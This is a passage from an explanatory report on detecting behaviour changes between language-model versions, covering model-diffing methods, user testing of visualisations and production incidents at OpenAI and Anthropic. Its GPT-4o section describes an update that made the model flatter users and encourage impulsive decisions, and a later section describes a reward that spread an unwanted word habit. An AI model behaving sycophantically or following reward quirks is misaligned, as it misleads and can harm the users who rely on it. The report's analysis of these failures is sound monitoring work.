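However, the method can describe a change only if the autoencoder has a suitable feature. Goodfire, the company that released this one, had removed many features related to harmful content. If an assistant started giving dangerous instructions, a monitor that relied on this autoencoder could therefore have trouble describing the change. The service that computed the features also accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text.

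### Which approach finds more?

Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with features than with language models alone. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with improved versions of both methods. In their language-model version, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two answers to the same prompt, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group. The researchers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat to find differences and 500 others to test them.

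They scored each statement on two measures. Frequency f is the share of prompts where the judge finds the described behaviour in either answer and can say which shows it more. Accuracy is how often the judge then picks the model the statement names. Together they give the overall difference:

V = f × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A statement that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right has V = 0.1, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. A developer would probably treat the two very differently.

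The two approaches did about equally well on both measures. The language model described broader behaviour, while the features often picked out specific symbols or words. For example, when a newer preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language model reported tables and the features showed more vertical bars and hyphens.

Google had not documented that change, but a simple count confirmed it. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, while mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Counting is a valuable check because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had found, summarised and judged the differences. If it misreads texts in the same way at each stage, holding back some of the data does not expose the error. Its judgements about factual mistakes are weaker evidence because it was instructed not to use outside knowledge.

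Kempf and colleagues also tested two models with known changes. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with a copy trained to give risky financial advice. With both methods, they found that the copy gave harmful advice. This finding was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). Its V is therefore 0.034, compared with 0.73 for the finding that the copy wrote shorter answers. A report that ranked changes by V would list the harmful advice far below the shorter answers.

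The other model was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method discovered this, although they did detect shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the training. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, and few of the prompts could have elicited it, so no method that uses only the answers could have found it with those prompts.

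### Finding words that one model predicts better

The methods so far compare texts that the models write. BehaviorBox, described by Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compares how well two models predict text that already exists. It represents each word w in a large collection by an embedding of the word in its context, e_w, and the probabilities that the two models gave it:

x_w = (e_w, p₁(w), p₂(w))

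The embedding has 768 numbers, so the two models' probabilities could easily have no influence. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scale the probabilities up until they account for 70% of the vector's magnitude. They train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on these vectors and look at the 50 words that activate each feature most strongly. They keep features for which the two probabilities typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the groups of words, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

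BehaviorBox compared models on about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic papers. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 predicted old-fashioned spellings and dialect better than the 7-billion-parameter versions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had worse perplexity than the base model, 13.9 compared with 9.9, but was better in 17 of the 26 groups that the method found, many of them involving narrative style and common phrases. Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B had almost the same perplexity, but comparisons between the two families produced the most groups.

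Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether their findings about how well the models predict words carried over to how often the models use them. They let the two 13B models generate text freely and compared how often eight strings appeared in 500 texts from each. Six of the eight predictions were confirmed at the 5% level, including that Llama would use more tabs and OLMo more commas. They did not correct for running eight tests. All six results would remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but only three would under the Bonferroni correction.

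BehaviorBox can detect differences too fine for a reader to notice. But it needs the probabilities that both models assign to text they did not write, which are easy to get when the weights are published but often impossible to get from a commercial service. The groups it finds also describe surface features of the text, so it takes further work to turn a finding like "better at predicting commas" into something a product team can use.

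### Drawing the answers as a graph

GROVE, the visualisation that Reif and colleagues built after their interviews, leaves the explanation to a person. It draws each answer as a chain of words, then merges words from different answers if they match or if an embedding model rates them as similar in context, unless merging them would create a loop. Common words become large nodes near the centre, and the chains split where the answers diverge and rejoin where they agree. Following the nodes alone could produce a sentence that no answer contained, so GROVE also draws each real answer as a continuous line.

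Reif and colleagues tested the graph against a plain list of the same answers in three studies with 47, 44 and 40 crowd-workers. The participants imagined that they were designing a fantasy game and looked at short descriptions of monsters and places. Each person used both views, with different texts in each:

| Task | Participants analysed | Accuracy with graph minus accuracy with list | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
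|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets is more diverse | 36 of 47 | +12 points | +3 to +21 | 0.012 |
| Answer questions about one set of 20 answers | 26 of 44 | −5.7 points | −9.8 to −1.5 | 0.009 |
| Compare answers to two different prompts | 40 of 40 | −10 points | −16 to −4 | 0.002 |

On the diversity task, participants were also about 11 seconds faster per question with the graph, though this could be chance (p = 0.052). They strongly preferred the graph for that task. For questions about a single set, they were split, with some strongly preferring the graph and others the list. About 80% liked the idea of combining the two.

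In the third task, which is the closest to explaining drift, participants had to say which prompt's answers mentioned a name or phrase more often, or which prompt had probably produced a given sentence. They did better with the list than with the graph. The graph is therefore more useful for noticing that an assistant has become repetitive than for working out how April's answers differ from May's.

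The first two results leave out people who ran out of time on one of the views, including 18 of the 44 in the second study, so the results may not hold for slower readers. In the diversity study, the right answer was always the set generated at the higher temperature, but the temperatures differed by only 0.1, so some of those sets may not have been more varied. All the texts were short, and a graph of long customer-support answers would be much harder to read.

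### From a description to a cause

A statement that separates two collections of text can be accurate without explaining why they differ. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that women mentioned children or family more often than men when describing happy moments. Family may matter more to women's happiness, or women may mention people of all kinds more often. The crowd-workers judging the texts may also have been quicker to see family in those that sounded as if women had written them.

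Pope and colleagues, like Kempf and colleagues, give both models the same prompts, so a change in what people ask cannot explain the shift. But this does not show what in a prompt sets off the new behaviour.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that explains a model's behaviour by running experiments in which it changes the prompt. CHIVE samples 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, and a language model looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of a prompt's answers. An investigating model then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new answers after each one and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

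In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code:

function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }

With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

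Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than assuming that CHIVE's written explanations are correct, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as having an effect if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15 points. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 13 points. A change of at least 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but some edits counted as having no effect may have a small real one.

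They used these edits to test whether tools that read a model's internal activity help to identify causes. A predicting model saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools. Two describe the internal activity in words: an activation oracle answers questions about it, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a description of it at each token. The third is a sparse autoencoder. For 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the AUROCs were:

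| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools' outputs usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only three. This suggests that a list of active concepts is weak evidence about causes. It does not undermine the use of sparse autoencoders to compare collections of text, which is a different task.

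A team with a strong language model may easily find plenty of plausible explanations for a behaviour but need experiments to choose among them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

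Asking a model to explain its own behaviour does not remove that need. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their answers, and the trained models predicted roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those effects equally well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own reasons. When models were trained to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

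A developer could use this kind of experiment to explain drift by making the same edits to the prompts for the old and new versions. Suppose that, according to a difference report, the new assistant refuses more often when customers mention a lawyer. The developer could remove the mention from those prompts and resample both versions. If the new version's refusals fell to the old version's level, the mention of a lawyer would be a real trigger. The developer would need access to the old version, because its saved answers don't cover the edited prompts. The experiment works best for frequent behaviour, because 30 answers are too few to measure a failure that occurs once in 1,000.

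Editing prompts can identify what triggers a behaviour, but finding what in the model's training or weights created it takes an experiment on the model itself. For instance, Pope and colleagues could test their explanation for the model's sudden digressions about Albania by repeating the ten edits with facts about other countries and checking whether the model digresses about those countries instead.

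## Production failures and what monitoring missed

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on changes they had made themselves, so they knew that something had changed and usually what it was. Engineers who run a commercial service have to discover both. Four cases from 2023 to 2026 show how hard this can be, even for the companies that built the models. In three of the cases, the main source is the company's own account, which outsiders mostly cannot check. The companies did not publish the data needed to test whether a different monitor would have raised an alarm sooner, so any claim that one would have is an inference.

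### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed GPT-4 had got worse since its release, and OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions OpenAI had released in March and June. Both were still available through the API, so the researchers could send the same prompts to each.

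The best-known result came from questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 prime numbers, and its accuracy fell sharply between March and June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Even when the March version wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the primes to divide by and then asserted that none of them divided the number, without doing the divisions.

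Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their breakdown of GPT-4's answers gives these accuracies:

| Numbers tested | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June column fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description. The March version did better on composites than they had found, probably because Chen and colleagues used easier ones. They sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30.

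Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its initial training, which is expensive and rarely repeated. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which capabilities the model displays for a given prompt. The code results support their reading. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started adding text around the code, and the first version of the study did not check whether the code itself was correct. GPT-4 also improved on some tasks. Its score on questions that require combining several facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

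Their objection is sound, because a model that gives the same answer to every question reveals little about its arithmetic. But they acknowledge that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. A product that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken in June, even if every program had been correct.

A very simple monitor could have detected this change with a few dozen prompts, because the average answer to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 and the share of "composite" answers rose from 36% to 99%. To explain the drop in accuracy, Chen and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but made almost no difference in June because the newer version did not follow it.

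### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran beforehand. Scores on its standard test sets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. No test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions in the A/B test.

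The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test seems to have measured the wrong thing. One of its measures was how often users gave answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. If they did here, the training would have made the model more agreeable, and this would have looked like an improvement in the A/B test. A shortage of data was probably not the problem, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

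A general test for any difference between the old and new versions would not have helped either, because OpenAI meant the new version to be different. A test aimed at sycophancy could have worked with few prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the old version endorsed an obviously bad plan in 5% of test conversations and the new one in 15%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes only about 140 conversations with each version.

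OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and was researching related problems, so someone could have written that test. A method that describes in words how outputs differ might also have found the problem without anyone naming it in advance. But it would have needed prompts from people looking for reassurance, and the change in tone that distracted the expert testers could also have dominated its report.

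OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that served Claude in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Models known to have suffered | Main fix |
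|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Servers gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler fault made the most probable token disappear | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5 | 4 September |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. An early public notice, which Willison quoted at the time, described a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4.1 and attributed it to an update of the serving software. By then, the routing fault had been active for three weeks.

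Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change that day in how the system distributed requests among servers.

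Each fault needs a different monitor. The nonsensical tokens included Thai and Chinese characters in answers to English questions, which a program can count without anyone reading the conversations. Suppose one in 100,000 English answers normally contains such characters, and the fault raises the rate to one in 10,000. In 100,000 answers, a healthy system would produce one case on average and a faulty system ten. An alarm set at five cases would go off falsely about 0.4% of the time and detect the fault about 97% of the time. Even a rare fault is easy to detect with a measure that is close to zero when the system is healthy. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

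The compiler fault was harder to reproduce. Claude's servers computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens as the most probable. As a result, the system sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This second fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were running.

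A monitor could send prompts that have one overwhelmingly likely next token and raise an alarm if the service returned a different one. It would have to send them through the production servers under normal load, because a test on a quiet machine might never produce the batch sizes that triggered the fault. Tracking log probabilities might not have caught the fault, since a service could calculate them correctly and then drop the most likely token when choosing its output.

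### How an average hides a small fault

The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. The change on 29 August sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the following calculation is only illustrative. Suppose healthy servers pass 80% of test tasks and faulty ones pass 60%. If a share s of the tasks reaches faulty servers, the average pass rate is

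(1 − s) × 80% + s × 60%

With s = 0.8%, the average falls from 80% to 79.84%. The standard formula for the number of tasks needed in each of two periods, for 80% power with a 5% threshold, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the average pass rates before and after the fault:

| Share of tasks reaching faulty servers | Drop in average pass rate | Tasks needed per period |
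|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.036 points | about 19 million |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 984,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| 100% | 20 points | about 80 |

The first row is the peak share on Amazon's Bedrock platform, where an outside auditor would have had almost no chance of noticing a drop in the average. Even at the 16% share, the auditor would have had to run all 2,600 tasks within about an hour, because the share was that high only for that long.

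The last row shows the gain from separating the results by server. If engineers can send test tasks directly to each group of servers, about 80 tasks per group are enough. If they cannot choose the server but can record which one answered, they need about 10,000 tasks for 80 to reach the faulty group by chance. That is about a hundredth of the number needed to see the fault in the overall average.

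Separating results by software version helps in the same way. Companies often install an update on a small share of their servers first. If the update reaches 5% of tasks and lowers their pass rate from 80% to 60%, detecting the drop in the overall average takes about 25,600 tasks per period. Comparing the old and new versions again takes about 80 tasks on each.

With 20 groups of servers, a Bonferroni correction would raise the number of tasks needed per group in each period from 80 to about 150, or 3,000 in total. The engineers would also have had to look separately at short requests on the long-input servers. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that those servers were bad at long inputs, so a test that sent them only long prompts might have found no problem. Counting the short requests would have revealed the misrouting without any judgement of quality.

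An average over all requests also understates how badly some people were affected. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted, and some had long runs of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic notes that this made users' reports confusing and contradictory.

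OpenAI used the same kind of breakdown that autumn, after users complained about its coding agent, Codex, while its main product measures looked normal. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. The finding had some support from a model that predicted whether users would keep using Codex, based on details such as their software version and the hardware that served them. The team also traced answers that switched language in mid-sentence to a fault that had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but it found no single large cause for the complaints.

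### Claude Code in March and April 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its production systems. The next spring, users again complained for weeks before the company found the causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | In effect | Where it applied |
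|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sessions that used the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The first change made medium effort the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting, and the company told users about the new default. After users reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic decided it had made the wrong trade-off. A monitor could have confirmed that Claude was reasoning less, but Anthropic already knew that. Whether the time saved was worth the loss of quality depended on what users wanted.

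The second change had a bug. Anthropic had meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after a long break, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

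A coding benchmark that runs each task from start to finish would never include the hour-long pause that triggered this bug, so running more tasks would not have helped. Comparing live sessions by software version and by whether they had been idle might have helped. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored work from earlier turns, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The most useful measurement may have been how often resumed sessions could reuse stored work, which does not involve analysing text and would probably have shown a sharp drop after 26 March.

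The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any decline. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place. The instruction was introduced on the day Opus 4.7 was released, so the engineers had no earlier period of normal use for that model and had to use its outputs without the line as the reference sample.

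By then, Claude Code also had an outside monitor. According to *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, its creators were responding to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. The tracker, run by Marginlab, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports how far the pass rate has to move before the tracker counts the change as statistically significant:

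| Tasks | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points |

The tracker cannot reliably detect changes as small as these thresholds, because when the real change equals the threshold, the measured change exceeds it only about half the time. The instruction to write less was in effect for four days, or about 200 tasks. If it lowered the pass rate from 50% to 47%, the tracker would have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of detecting the drop. In a Hacker News discussion of this kind of daily test, a co-creator of the SWE-bench programming benchmark recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day.

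The overlapping changes would also have distorted the results of a monitor that used recent data as its reference. At least one of the other two changes was in effect on 25 of the 30 days before 16 April, so those days would have been a poor reference for the answers from 16 to 20 April. Results from February would have been a better reference for the models already in use then.

All three changes were in Anthropic's products, and the company found that its API was unaffected. Auditors testing the endpoint would therefore have found nothing wrong, even with tests sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning.

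### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, mostly in metaphors. No evaluation score had fallen. OpenAI found the increase while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar, after a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check.

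The cause became clear only after the release of GPT-5.4, when OpenAI divided its traffic by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that a reward used to train this personality favoured answers with creatures in them, and that the habit had spread to answers without the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit.

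A list of the words whose frequency changed most between releases might have included "goblin" even if nobody had thought to look for it. The list would also have included many words whose changes were harmless, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming when it first saw them.

Much less public information is available about several other incidents. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes the head of Codex as saying his team had fixed two issues that could explain a decline over about 48 hours, but OpenAI published no detailed explanation. In August, GPT-5.6 Terra returned incomplete or malformed answers to some customers for about ten and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses*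 (2026). On 27 October, OpenAI announced another investigation in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) but gave no cause.

*A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims*, by one user, compares runs of the same 21 programming tasks on 5 and 18 May. GPT-5.5 solved 19 the first time and 18 the second. If the runs are treated as independent samples, 21 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is about 35 percentage points or more. The second run also came after OpenAI announced its fix, so it could not have measured the decline that the company confirmed.

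### User reports as a signal

Users provided the first warning in both of Anthropic's cases, and their feedback helped OpenAI recognise the sycophancy problem within days. Users can catch problems that a test set misses because they use many combinations of software, hardware and settings, leave sessions idle for an hour, and notice faults that nobody has written a test for. Willison (2026) observed that the many complaints about Claude Code had turned out to be "grounded in real problems".

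But users may also complain when nothing has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a popular explanation for the complaints of 2023, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. A company therefore needs to know how many complaints it normally receives, and even then a simple count can miss a small fault. Suppose users give a thumbs down to 1% of healthy answers and 2% of faulty ones. A fault in 0.8% of traffic would raise the overall rate from 1% to 1.008%, which takes about 24 million answers per period to detect with 80% power. A large service has that many, but a critical news story could easily change the rate by more than the fault does.

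Written reports are more informative than ratings because they describe what went wrong. A few reports of Thai characters in English answers would be strong evidence of a fault, even if most users were satisfied. Ratings can also rise when a model's behaviour gets worse, as they probably did with GPT-4o.

Users may correctly notice a problem without knowing its cause. Before Anthropic published its findings in April 2026, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News to a user who had written a detailed analysis of the decline. He explained that one recent change hid Claude's reasoning from the screen but did not reduce it.

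Outsiders sometimes find the cause of a failure. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault in Codex that first shipped on 1 October 2025 and was still there when OpenAI published the results of its investigation at the end of that month. A security measure changed the settings that Codex passed to the programs it ran, and in some setups those programs fell back on other ways of working. Fitch notes that the fault gave no obvious error message and appeared only in the released version, on certain users' systems. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and instructions for reproducing it. It is unknown how many of the earlier complaints the fault explains.

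During the 2025 investigation, the Codex team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day and could check whether they were concentrated on particular machines.
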